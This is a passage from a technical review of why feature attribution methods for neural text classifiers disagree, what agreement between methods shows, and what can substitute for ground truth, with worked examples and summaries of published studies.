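The interventional score is a first-order estimate, so it can fail in the same way as attribution patching. In the table's covariance example, setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 on one prompt and leaves it at 0 on the other, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe happens to give the correct value, but the interventional score is −1, twice the true effect.

In the real models, the estimate worked well for moderate changes. When steering used a latent's maximum observed activation, the estimate had the correct sign for nearly all pairs and was nearly always closer to the measured effect than the probe's slope was. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from the estimate by more than half its size for most pairs, so anyone steering that strongly would need to measure the effect directly. Measurement may also be necessary at other layers,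 since Guo and colleagues tested only one layer per model. Their Llama results rest on only 23 pairs.

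## Why do methods disagree?

Two attribution methods can rank the same features in opposite orders without either making a mistake. Take a model with five inputs:

f = ab + 1.2(c + d − cd) + 0.55e

Every input equals 1 and has a baseline of 0. The output is 2.75, and the baseline output is 0. In a film-review classifier, inputs a and b could stand for "not" and "bad", which raise the positive score only as a pair. Inputs c and d could stand for "superb" and "excellent". Having either word or both adds 1.2 points. Input e could be "funny", which adds 0.55 points whatever else the text contains.

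| Input | Leave-one-out | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| e | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Total | 2.55 | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Setting a to 0 removes the first term, so a's leave-one-out score is 1. Setting c to 0 doesn't change the output, because d still supplies the 1.2 points. Gradient × input gives the same scores because f is linear in each input when the others are held fixed.

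Integrated Gradients raises all five inputs together from 0 to 1. When they reach α, the slope for input a is α, which averages 0.5 over the path, and the slope for input c is 1.2(1 − α), which averages 0.6. The Shapley value averages what each input adds. Input a adds 1 point if b is already present and nothing otherwise, so its average is 0.5. Input c adds 1.2 points only if d is still absent, so its average is 0.6.

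Leave-one-out ranks a and b highest and c and d lowest, while Integrated Gradients does the reverse. Their Spearman correlation is −1, even though each method has correctly computed its estimand, the quantity it is designed to measure.

### Features that need or replace each other

All the disagreement comes from features a and b, which work only together, and from features c and d, which can replace each other. We can see this by treating the scores as predictions of how far the output will fall when we remove features.

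| Features removed | Actual fall | Predicted by leave-one-out and gradient × input | Predicted by Integrated Gradients and Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| a and b | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c and d | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| All five | 2.75 | 2.55 | 2.75 |

Leave-one-out correctly gives the effect of each single removal, but it counts the joint effect of a and b twice and misses the joint effect of c and d. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value correctly give the effect of removing each whole pair, but not the effect of removing only one of its members.

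*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice as one between pure, full and partial effects. A feature's pure effect is the change from adding it to an empty input, and its full effect is the change from removing it from the complete input. The Shapley value is a partial effect. For c, the pure effect is 1.2, the full effect is 0 and the Shapley value is 0.6. The paper proves that if two such methods represent absent features in the same way, the difference between their scores consists entirely of interactions between features.

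The disagreement therefore disappears among inputs where the interacting feature doesn't vary. With b fixed at 1, the term ab is just a, and every method assigns a score of 1 to a. GRANITE uses this idea to divide a dataset into regions where different methods agree.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove that the scores of all fourteen methods are weighted sums of independent effects and interactions. The methods differ mainly in the weights. For example, a classifier recognises study rooms with the function 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book. When all three objects are present, leave-one-out gives the book the whole interaction, for a score of 5 (3 + 2), while the Shapley value gives it a third, for about 3.67 (3 + 2/3).

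Deng and colleagues argue that a faithful method must share out each interaction exactly once. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value do this, but leave-one-out doesn't, since its three scores add up to 9 when the output is 5. The requirement is reasonable for dividing up the output, but someone who wants to know what would happen without the book needs its leave-one-out score of 5.

### Simple functions over different neighbourhoods

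Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a more general account. They show that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model around the input and use its coefficients as the scores. The methods differ in which altered inputs they fit the function over (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the error of the fit. The table gives seven of the eight, with a baseline of zero.

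| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Input plus extremely small noise | The model's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Input plus larger noise | The model's slopes |
| Gradient × input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | The model's slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | The model's slopes |
| Leave-one-out | Input without one feature | The change in output |
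| LIME | Input without random sets of features, with more weight on small sets | The output |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with weights that produce Shapley values | The output |

For the five-input function, changing the neighbourhood can change the ranking. Suppose we keep each feature with probability q, independently of the others, and fit a linear function to the outputs by least squares. The coefficients are q for a and b, 1.2(1 − q) for c and d, and 0.55 for e. If q is 0.5, these match the scores from Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. If q is 0.6, the scores are 0.6, 0.48 and 0.55, which gives the same ranking as leave-one-out. LIME gives more weight to lightly altered texts, which shifts the scores in the same direction as a higher q, so the width of its weighting can decide which words rank first.

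Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a linear function fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear function can achieve over all inputs. They prove this by finding an input where the fit is bad and building a neighbourhood that includes it. The theorem rules out a method that is best everywhere, but the bad neighbourhood may contain only inputs that nobody cares about.

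Han and colleagues also found this effect in a practical test. They trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set these features to zero, the five methods that scale the input or remove features were best at identifying unimportant ones. When they added noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were best. Methods therefore do better on this kind of test when their neighbourhood resembles the test's alterations.

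Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method that recovers the model's coefficients when the model is linear. For continuous inputs, this criterion favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which suit users who want to measure sensitivity but not those who want each feature's contribution. None of the eight methods meets the criterion for discrete inputs, such as tokens.

This account does not cover layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT because their rules depend on how the network is built. They can therefore produce different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

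### Tracing a disagreement to a choice

Sarpong and Commey reduce the differences between methods to five choices. The term ab is enough to illustrate all of them.

| Choice | Question it answers | Effect on the scores of a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Leave-one-out gives b 1 if absence means zero, but 0 if we infer the missing b from a and the two always occur together |
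| Reference | What do we compare the input with? | Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from a baseline of (0, 0), but (1, 0) from a baseline of (0, 1) |
| Path | Which route leads from the baseline to the input? | Raising both together gives (0.5, 0.5), but raising a before b gives (0, 1) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | A linear fit gives (0.5, 0.5) if we keep each feature half the time, but (0.6, 0.6) if we keep it 60% of the time |
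| Conservation rule | What quantity do we pass back through the network? | A rule can split the score of the product equally, or treat a as a constant and pass everything to b |

The path also explains why Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, which match here, can differ elsewhere. For a²b with both inputs at 1, Integrated Gradients gives a ⅔ and b ⅓, because the output is more sensitive to a than to b along the straight line. The Shapley value gives each ½, because it uses only the outputs with each feature either present or absent.

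Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by rerunning it with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no difference that could explain it.

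The first check can catch differences that are easy to overlook. For example, Nguyen points out that the gradient of a token's log-probability equals the gradient of its logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. If an input word raises every logit equally, the gradient therefore shows the word affecting the logit but not the log-probability.

Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients disagree on the five-input function because leave-one-out removes features one at a time, while Integrated Gradients follows a path. The protocol would instead report a substantive disagreement, because the two methods share the same target, features and baseline and have no approximation error. The second check should therefore cover all five choices. Two methods that then pass every check will usually be computing the same quantity, and any remaining difference points to a software mistake.

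Sarpong and Commey go too far when they also state as a principle that disagreement between methods with different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". With a common baseline, leave-one-out and the Shapley value give the same scores on additive models, so a difference between their exact scores shows that features interact in the model. In the example, scores of 0 and 0.6 for c show that other features can replace it.

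*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces Krishna and colleagues' comparison on data about criminal defendants. It also concludes that most of the disagreement comes from how methods measure effects, not from differences in quality. Probes and interventions on a model's latents also differ because they measure different quantities.

### Why transformers resist additive scores

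Methods would have less room to disagree if transformers behaved almost additively. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers can't represent an additive function of their tokens, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

The proof uses texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect". In an additive model, each extra "perfect" changes the output by that word's weight. An attention head computes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. If every token is "perfect", the head averages identical vectors and gets the same result for one copy as for ten. Later steps receive the same values, so the output stays the same.

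Repeated words therefore behave like c and d. Suppose a model outputs 2 when a text contains at least one copy of "perfect" and 0 when it contains none. If the text contains two copies, leave-one-out gives each copy 0, while the Shapley value gives each copy 1.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. A network with these embeddings could in principle count the copies, but Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size couldn't undo the averaging for every possible text. They tested this by training models on artificial texts with a vocabulary of ten words, where the log-odds of the label were exactly the sum of the words' weights. Simple feedforward networks learned the sum fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 all use positional embeddings, but their outputs barely changed as the number of copies of "perfect"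 increased.

The alternative that Leemann and colleagues propose, called SLALOM, gives each token two scores:

F = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

A token's value vᵢ is the output it would produce alone, and its importance sᵢ determines its weight when other tokens are present. Suppose "great" has a value of 2 and three times the weight of "the", which has a value of 0.4. The output is 2 for "great" and (3 × 2 + 0.4)/4 = 1.6 for "the great". When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than the next best method. It had no such advantage in ranking tokens by importance. A version that combines the two scores into one did as well as SHAP on average in a deletion test with film reviews.

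The theorem concerns a single additive function that has to hold for all texts, whereas an attribution only has to describe the model around one text, where an additive approximation may still be good. Still, the theorem fits Neely and colleagues' finding that methods agreed much less on DistilBERT than on an LSTM, although an LSTM isn't additive either.

### Errors of approximation

Two methods can disagree without either being flawed if they compute different quantities, though a user may have picked the wrong one for the question. A method is flawed if it approximates its own quantity badly or favours certain features for reasons unrelated to the model.

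Methods that don't use random sampling can also have approximation error. If we calculate Integrated Gradients for the five-input function from only five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the average α is 0.6 instead of 0.5. As a result, a and b score 0.6, c and d score 0.48, and e scores 0.55. This ranking is the reverse of the correct one and matches the leave-one-out ranking exactly. The completeness check shows a gap of only 1.5%, because the scores add up to 2.71 instead of 2.75. With 20 points placed in the same way, the order is correct.

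Using more points doesn't always shrink the completeness gap. In Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model, whose output jumps along the path, the median gap rose from 56% with 20 points to 121% with 50, and was still large with 200. For such a model, rerunning the method with more points doesn't provide a reliable reference for Sarpong and Commey's third check. The size of the gap was also only weakly related to how far the ranking beat random orders, with correlations of −0.26 for deleting tokens and −0.22 for adding them.

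### Preferences for words and positions

Guided backpropagation clearly produces scores that don't depend on the model as they should. This variant of the gradient discards negative values on the way back through the network. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that it essentially reconstructs part of the input, and Han and colleagues exclude it from their account for a similar reason. The evidence is harder to interpret for the methods commonly used on text.

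In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) looked for such preferences by training BERT and its successor ModernBERT on data with nothing to learn. They built three artificial datasets of 20-token texts with random labels. One mixed the tokens "table", "the" and full stops at random, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third contained shuffled punctuation marks. Each dataset had 8,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, and they trained each model with ten random seeds. As expected, the models classified the texts no better than chance.

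For each test text, Kamp and colleagues recorded the position and type of the token with the highest score under six methods. They then compared the distribution of these top tokens with an even spread, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The table shows averages over the three datasets.

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Token type, BERT | Token type, ModernBERT |
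|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, multiplied by input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients, not multiplied | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest biases on average. For ModernBERT on texts of full stops and commas, it was strongly biased towards the start, with a distance of 0.66. Attributions for ModernBERT generally had weaker position biases than those for BERT, but stronger biases towards particular tokens. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose position bias differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread.

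Kamp and colleagues conclude that such preferences come from the method, because the data gave the model no reason to rely on any position or token. But a network trained on random labels still computes some function, and its output may really be more sensitive to the first token. The preferred positions also varied with the seed, with an average distance between runs of 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT, whereas a preference that came from the method alone would be the same in every run. The plain gradient differs from the other methods, but this doesn't settle whether the preferences come from the method, since the gradient measures sensitivity and most of the others estimate contributions.

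The faithfulness tests in the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, but both tests measured changes in the probability of the correct label. When labels are random, a change in the output is as likely to raise that probability as to lower it, so the average would be near zero even if the top tokens had large effects.

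Kamp and colleagues also tested models that had learned their task, detecting causal texts with F1 scores above 0.98. They combined three sentences that all described causes, or three that did not, and presented each set in all six possible orders. If neither the model nor the method had a position bias, the top token should fall equally often in the first, middle and last sentence. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last. For ModernBERT on causal texts, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 with Partition SHAP and 0.01 with LIME.

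Since the model and texts were the same, the difference between 0.11 and 0.01 must come from the methods. They may differ in how they handle interactions between the three sentences, any one of which might be enough for the model to detect a cause. Replacing the favoured tokens and measuring the change in the model's output would help to show whether the model depends on them.

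## What does agreement show when the right answer is unknown?

Two attribution methods can agree or disagree about the same output for several reasons, only some of which concern whether the scores are right. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the scores are right, though people who compare methods often hope it will.

| Result | Possible cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | One method is wrong | Integrated Gradients with too few points on its path, compared with exact Shapley values |
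| Low agreement | Both methods are wrong | A gradient and a linear probe that both misjudge the effect of strong steering |
| Low agreement | Both are right about different quantities | Leave-one-out and the Shapley value, for two words that can replace each other |
| Low agreement | Noise | KernelSHAP and LIME with small samples |
| High agreement | Both methods are right | Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out on a linear model |
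| High agreement | A shared bias | Two methods that both favour nouns, whatever the model relies on |
| High agreement | Nearly identical formulas | DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on an LSTM |

In the last case, Jukić and colleagues found a correlation of 1.00 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP on all four of their datasets. This confirms that the software computed nearly the same thing twice, but it is not evidence that the formula suits the model. On DistilBERT, the same two methods had Pearson correlations of only 0.30 to 0.51, so how closely two formulas agree can depend on the model.

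### How much agreement raises the odds

Suppose a text has ten words and the output depends most on one of them. Two methods each select that word half the time. When a method is wrong, it is equally likely to select any of the other nine words, and the methods' errors are independent.

Both methods are right in 25% of cases and both are wrong in another 25%. When both are wrong, they pick the same word one time in nine, which is 2.8% of all cases. They therefore agree in 27.8% of cases, and the word they agree on is right in 90% of those (25/27.8).

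The methods disagree in the other 72.2% of cases. Each is right while the other is wrong in 25% of all cases, or 35% of disagreements, and neither is right in 31% of disagreements. A user who always settles conflicts in favour of the same method, as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants did with KernelSHAP, would be wrong in about two-thirds of them.

These figures depend on independent errors. If the two methods make identical errors, they always agree, and agreement leaves the chance of being right at 50%. Methods can also make mistakes on different texts but tend to pick the same wrong word when both fail. If each method is right with probability p, and two wrong methods name the same word with probability s, then

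P(right, given agreement) = p² / [p² + (1 − p)² · s]

| Each method is right | Errors spread evenly over nine words (s = 1/9) | Errors always on the same wrong word (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 36% | 6% |
| 50% of the time | 90% | 50% |
| 80% of the time | 99% | 94% |

Agreement can even make a word less likely to be right. If two methods are each right 20% of the time and always choose the same word when both are wrong, they agree on the wrong word far more often than on the right one. Suppose each method is right with probability p, independently of the other, and s is the chance that they choose the same word when both are wrong. Agreement then raises the chance that the word is right above p only if s is less than p/(1 − p). A shared preference for the first token or for a part of speech could raise s above that limit.

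A third method helps if its errors are also independent. In the example with 50% accuracy, a third method that gives the same word raises the chance that the word is right from 90% to 99%, while a near-copy of one of the first two leaves it at 90%.

The Bau Lab course notes are therefore right that high agreement increases confidence, provided the methods are accurate enough and tend to make different mistakes. But users can't calculate by how much, because estimating p and s requires knowing the right answers. The calculation also assumes there is only one right answer, which isn't true if the methods measure different quantities.

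### Agreement as robustness, and the objection to it

*XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical indicator of robustness. It compares LIME with KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values from the structure of decision trees. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are both meant to give Shapley values, so agreement between them mainly shows that the approximation is accurate. Agreement with LIME is stronger evidence of robustness, because LIME fits its linear function with different weights from KernelSHAP.

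Ma and Wang (2026), in *EEG-Xplain*, take a similar approach with models that classify recordings of brain activity. They apply gradient, perturbation and activation methods, and judge how reliable the results are by their consistency across methods and by AOPC, the average change in output as the user removes the top features. Using both measures is more informative than agreement alone because AOPC measures how the model responds to an intervention.

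Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that agreement makes the choice of method matter less, though it doesn't make a model easier to understand. This holds whether or not the scores are right. If five methods all rank the word "terrible" first, a report will name "terrible" whichever of the five its author picked.

After Jain and Wallace's work on attention, several researchers presented higher correlations with established attribution methods as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. Neely and colleagues object to this, questioning whether any method can serve as the standard for judging others when performance varies with the task, the model and the test. Using Integrated Gradients as the standard would also penalise any method that improved on it, because a better method would have to give different scores.

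Neely and colleagues instead recommend trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This test measures plausibility rather than agreement, and it would have counted against LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier.

Jukić and colleagues defend agreement as one source of evidence among several. They acknowledge that this use of agreement assumes most methods are close to the truth, which they can't verify. They also argue that a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for a decision, so disagreement means that at least one method is unfaithful. The five-input function is a counterexample, because leave-one-out and the Shapley value rank its inputs in opposite orders and both are correct.

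*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations for models that detect poultry disease from sound, cautions that methods may agree on a persistent but irrelevant feature, such as constant background noise, and so make it look like a robust finding. Comparisons of similarity also often fail to test whether the agreement exceeds chance. However, agreement on background noise is an error only if the model ignores the noise. If the model relies on it, even though it is irrelevant to the disease, the methods have correctly identified a fault in the model.

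### Disagreement as a warning

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues' results on medical abstracts suggested that disagreement between methods could flag unreliable predictions, but Jukić and colleagues found less agreement on texts the model always got right than on those it never got right. They grouped texts by how often the model classified them correctly at five points during training, then measured the average Pearson correlation between methods in each group. Averaged over the four datasets, the correlation was 0.30 for texts the model always classified correctly, 0.44 for those it got right two or three times, and 0.35 for those it never did.

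A user who treated low agreement as a warning would therefore have flagged many of the easiest texts. Jukić and colleagues suggest that easy texts contain many clues to the same answer, so small changes barely affect the output. The result for medical abstracts doesn't outweigh this evidence, because it rests on a single category with low accuracy.

### What complete and linear methods can all miss

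Several methods can agree on a score that doesn't help answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the baseline output can be an average over several inputs. Linearity here means that when the model's output is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

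A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 3, and compare two models:

- Model A: the output equals x.
- Model B: the output rises by 2 per unit until x reaches 2, then falls by 1 per unit.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input. Because x is the only feature, every complete method must give it a score of 3 in both models, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree exactly. But a small increase in x raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, and a user can't tell which will happen from these scores. The plain gradient disagrees with them on model B, where it is −1, and its sign gives the correct direction.

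The theorem covers any question about how the output behaves when one feature moves within a chosen distance of its current value. Suppose a user wants to use the feature's score to predict whether the output would rise or fall. If the user's rule has a guaranteed 80% probability of detecting a fall, the theorem limits its guaranteed probability of detecting a rise to 20%. The user could do equally well by ignoring the score and answering "falling" at random 80% of the time.

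The theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range that the question concerns.
- The set of possible models is flexible enough to include any combination of the behaviour in question near the input and simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

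The proof constructs a model for any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score. It keeps the function the same near the input and changes it further away, until the difference from the baseline produces the required score. Every complete and linear method gives the feature that same score, so the proof relies on models for which these methods agree about the feature, although Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem to argue that disagreement between methods is not accidental.

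The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP fails on a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. They considered a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that under certain baselines, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the local slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

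They also trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the right answers, they ran each model on 20 altered copies of the input, with the feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

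None of these experiments used text. With text, people more often ask what would happen if a word were missing than if its embedding changed slightly. If a missing word is one set to its baseline value, the theorem doesn't apply, because the range of inputs in question includes the baseline. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can still misstate the effect of removing one word when words interact. Predicting the effect of replacing "good" with "fine" is closer to the problem in the theorem, because the score compares "good" with the baseline, not with "fine".

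### Training a model until its attributions agree

Researchers can also increase agreement by changing the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues do this with a training objective called PEAR, which rewards agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients:

loss = (1 − λ) · task loss − λ · [μ · Spearman + (1 − μ) · Pearson]

The weight λ sets the importance of agreement relative to accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. (The printed formula has a plus sign before the second term, which would reward disagreement if taken literally.)

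They trained small neural networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On housing data, with λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new examples. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training objective, rose from 56% to 79%. Chance agreement on this measure is 50%, so the corrected score for SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 0.12 to 0.58. On a dataset about electricity prices, agreement between LIME and other methods increased, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

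To check whether training produced agreement by making the scores meaningless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that couldn't help with the task and counted how often at least one appeared in a method's top five. For LIME on the electricity data, at least one appeared in 11.8% of explanations for ordinary models and 9.1% for models trained to agree, compared with over 98% by chance. For SmoothGrad on a banking dataset, training reduced the share from 43.1% to less than 1%.

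This is a partial test of correctness. It shows that the methods still separate useless features from useful ones, but not whether they rank the useful ones correctly. It also assumes that the models ignore the random features. If ordinary training on the banking data left the model slightly dependent on them, SmoothGrad's 43.1% may have been partly correct.

Training for agreement also made the models closer to linear, but this alone doesn't seem to explain the result. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made models more linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement barely improved. This may be because the plain gradient and the usual form of Integrated Gradients can differ even on a linear model.

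Jukić and colleagues increased agreement without including it in the objective. They suspected that methods disagree because the model's internal vectors for different words become too similar, which makes it hard to trace the output back to single words. They tried two training penalties. Conicity penalises vectors that point in the same direction as the text's average vector. Tying keeps each word's final vector hᵢ close to its original embedding eᵢ by penalising

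(1/T) · Σ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

where T is the number of tokens. The table averages their results over four text datasets. Agreement is the mean Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and their SHAP versions, and F1 measures classification performance.

| Model and measure | No penalty | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, agreement | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, F1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
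| DistilBERT, agreement | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| DistilBERT, F1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Tying raised agreement on every dataset for both models, but conicity had little or no effect on three of the four datasets for DistilBERT. Performance fell only slightly, partly because Jukić and colleagues kept a penalised model only if its validation F1 score was within three points of the original model's.

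Jukić and colleagues note that earlier researchers designed both penalties to make attention more faithful, and conclude that unfaithfulness and disagreement have a common cause. But part of the earlier evidence was a measure of agreement. Neely and colleagues report that conicity had raised the correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients. Jukić and colleagues measured agreement and performance, but didn't test whether the scores became more faithful.

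A simpler explanation is that tying makes each word's vector depend less on its context. Words then interact less, which leaves less for attribution methods to disagree about. This would be useful to a developer who can choose which model to deploy, but not to someone investigating an existing model, because the methods would be agreeing about a different network.

### Averaging several methods

Instead of changing the model, a user can average the scores of several methods. Averaging reduces errors that differ between methods but leaves shared errors in place. If each of K methods has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two methods have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

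σ² · [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

Averaging six methods with independent errors reduces the variance to a sixth of a single method's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 58%, which is worse than averaging two independent methods. Adding more methods with the same correlation cannot bring it below 50%.

This calculation applies only if all the methods estimate the same quantity. If leave-one-out scores a word 0 and the Shapley value scores it 0.6, the average, 0.3, is neither the effect of removing the word nor its share of the output.

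Mamalakis and colleagues go a step further and train a network to produce the explanations for their Alzheimer's classifier, using either latents or the layer's original activations. The training target is a weighted mean of the scores from six methods, and the loss has four parts:

loss = 0.1/RIS + 0.3/ROS + 0.1 · sparseness + 0.5 · distance from the weighted mean

RIS and ROS measure instability under small changes to the input. Sparseness is 0 when all features have scores of equal size and close to 1 when one feature has almost all of the attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues want low instability and high sparseness, but three of the four terms in their printed formula have the opposite effect. Minimising 1/RIS and 1/ROS rewards instability, and minimising sparseness spreads the scores out. Judging by the stability results, the formula may not match the code they ran.

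The table gives their results for the Alzheimer's class in the two-class test on the original dataset.

| Method | Sparseness | RIS | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, latents | 0.52 | 23.56 | 34.93 |
| Gradient × activation, latents | 0.20 | 5.63 | 16.93 |
| Integrated Gradients, latents | 0.12 | 5.62 | 16.93 |
| Trained explainer, original activations | 0.42 | 5.05 | 16.35 |
| Trained explainer, latents | 0.27 | 1.62 | 12.93 |

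The trained explainer was the most stable, especially with latents. A network trained to predict explanations may give similar scores to similar inputs because its output changes smoothly, whether or not the classifier behaves that way. The measures also seem to depend only weakly on the scores. For three gradient-based methods, ROS was almost always close to 16.93 across classes and datasets.

Mamalakis and colleagues present the framework as a way to reduce variability between methods, but they report sparseness, RIS and ROS, not how far the six methods agreed with one another before or after the change to latents. They also didn't alter the highest-scoring features to see whether the classifier depended on them. Replacing six explanations with one hides the disagreement without resolving it. They report that the weighted mean "does not yield superior explanations", although matching it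 has the largest weight in the loss.

In their only other test, they gave ChatGPT-5.1 files of highlighted text and asked which file came from patients with the disease. It answered correctly for every version of the explainer in both two-class tests, but with three classes it succeeded only for the versions that used latents. At best, this shows that the highlights looked medically meaningful, which is evidence of plausibility. Even that evidence is weak, because the files also contained the full text, so ChatGPT could have answered without using the highlights.

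### Agreement by copying

A language model's description of its own reasoning can agree with an attribution because the attribution was in the prompt. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, asked Qwen 2.5 7B to predict acute kidney injury in 300 hospital admissions and to list the five most important features. They compared each list with the top five SHAP features of XGBoost, a decision-tree model that was trained on the same task and was right 82% of the time. In some tests, the prompt included XGBoost's SHAP features, four solved examples, or both.

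The disagreement score is 1 minus Kendall's tau, so 0 means identical rankings and 2 means opposite ones. Features missing from one list are treated as tied for sixth place in that list.

| Prompt | Disagreement | Overlap of top five (Jaccard) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data only | 1.536 | 0.15 | 49% |
| With SHAP features | 0.881 | 0.66 | 52% |
| With solved examples | 1.395 | 0.20 | 68% |
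| With both | 0.378 | 0.74 | 75% |

Showing Qwen the SHAP features greatly increased agreement but barely changed its predictions. Qwen still missed most cases of kidney injury, even though it listed the features that XGBoost had used and almost always agreed about whether they raised or lowered the risk. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption". Solved examples raised accuracy by 19 points but changed agreement little. Agreement was therefore a poor guide to whether Qwen had learned to do the task.

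This comparison involves two models, so Qwen's features could differ from XGBoost's without either explanation being wrong. Dasula and colleagues also didn't test which features Qwen's predictions depended on. Still, the result shows that agreement isn't independent evidence when one explanation is an input to the other.

Disagreement can still be useful if researchers check it against known outcomes. Dasula and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether Qwen would be right about each patient, using several measures of disagreement together with the confidence of Qwen and XGBoost. Given one patient Qwen had classified correctly and one it had misclassified, this model scored the correctly classified patient higher 71% of the time, while Qwen's stated confidence did so 53% of the time. Some of that improvement may come from XGBoost's confidence rather than from the disagreement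 measures, and they report no version without it to rule this out. Hospital records provided the outcomes for this check, but they don't show which features Qwen relied on.

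## What can stand in for ground truth?

No record exists of which features a model relied on, so researchers need a substitute to test attribution scores against. They can train a model to rely on known words, generate data from a known rule, or use sentences in which grammar determines the answer. They can also change the input and measure the effect, or ask people which words matter.

### Planted words

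The special tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted in training texts come close to ground truth, because the researchers checked that their classifiers used them. They planted three kinds of rule in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless:

- Single token: one special token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: these tokens determine the label only if a third special token is also present.
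- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They inserted the tokens at random places in real texts, relabelled the texts according to the rule, and added them to the original training data. The trained models were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts containing the planted tokens. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the other words didn't reveal the label. The results were very similar when the planted tokens contradicted the review's original label, so the tokens clearly outweighed the other words, although a word such as "superb" could still have had some effect on the output.

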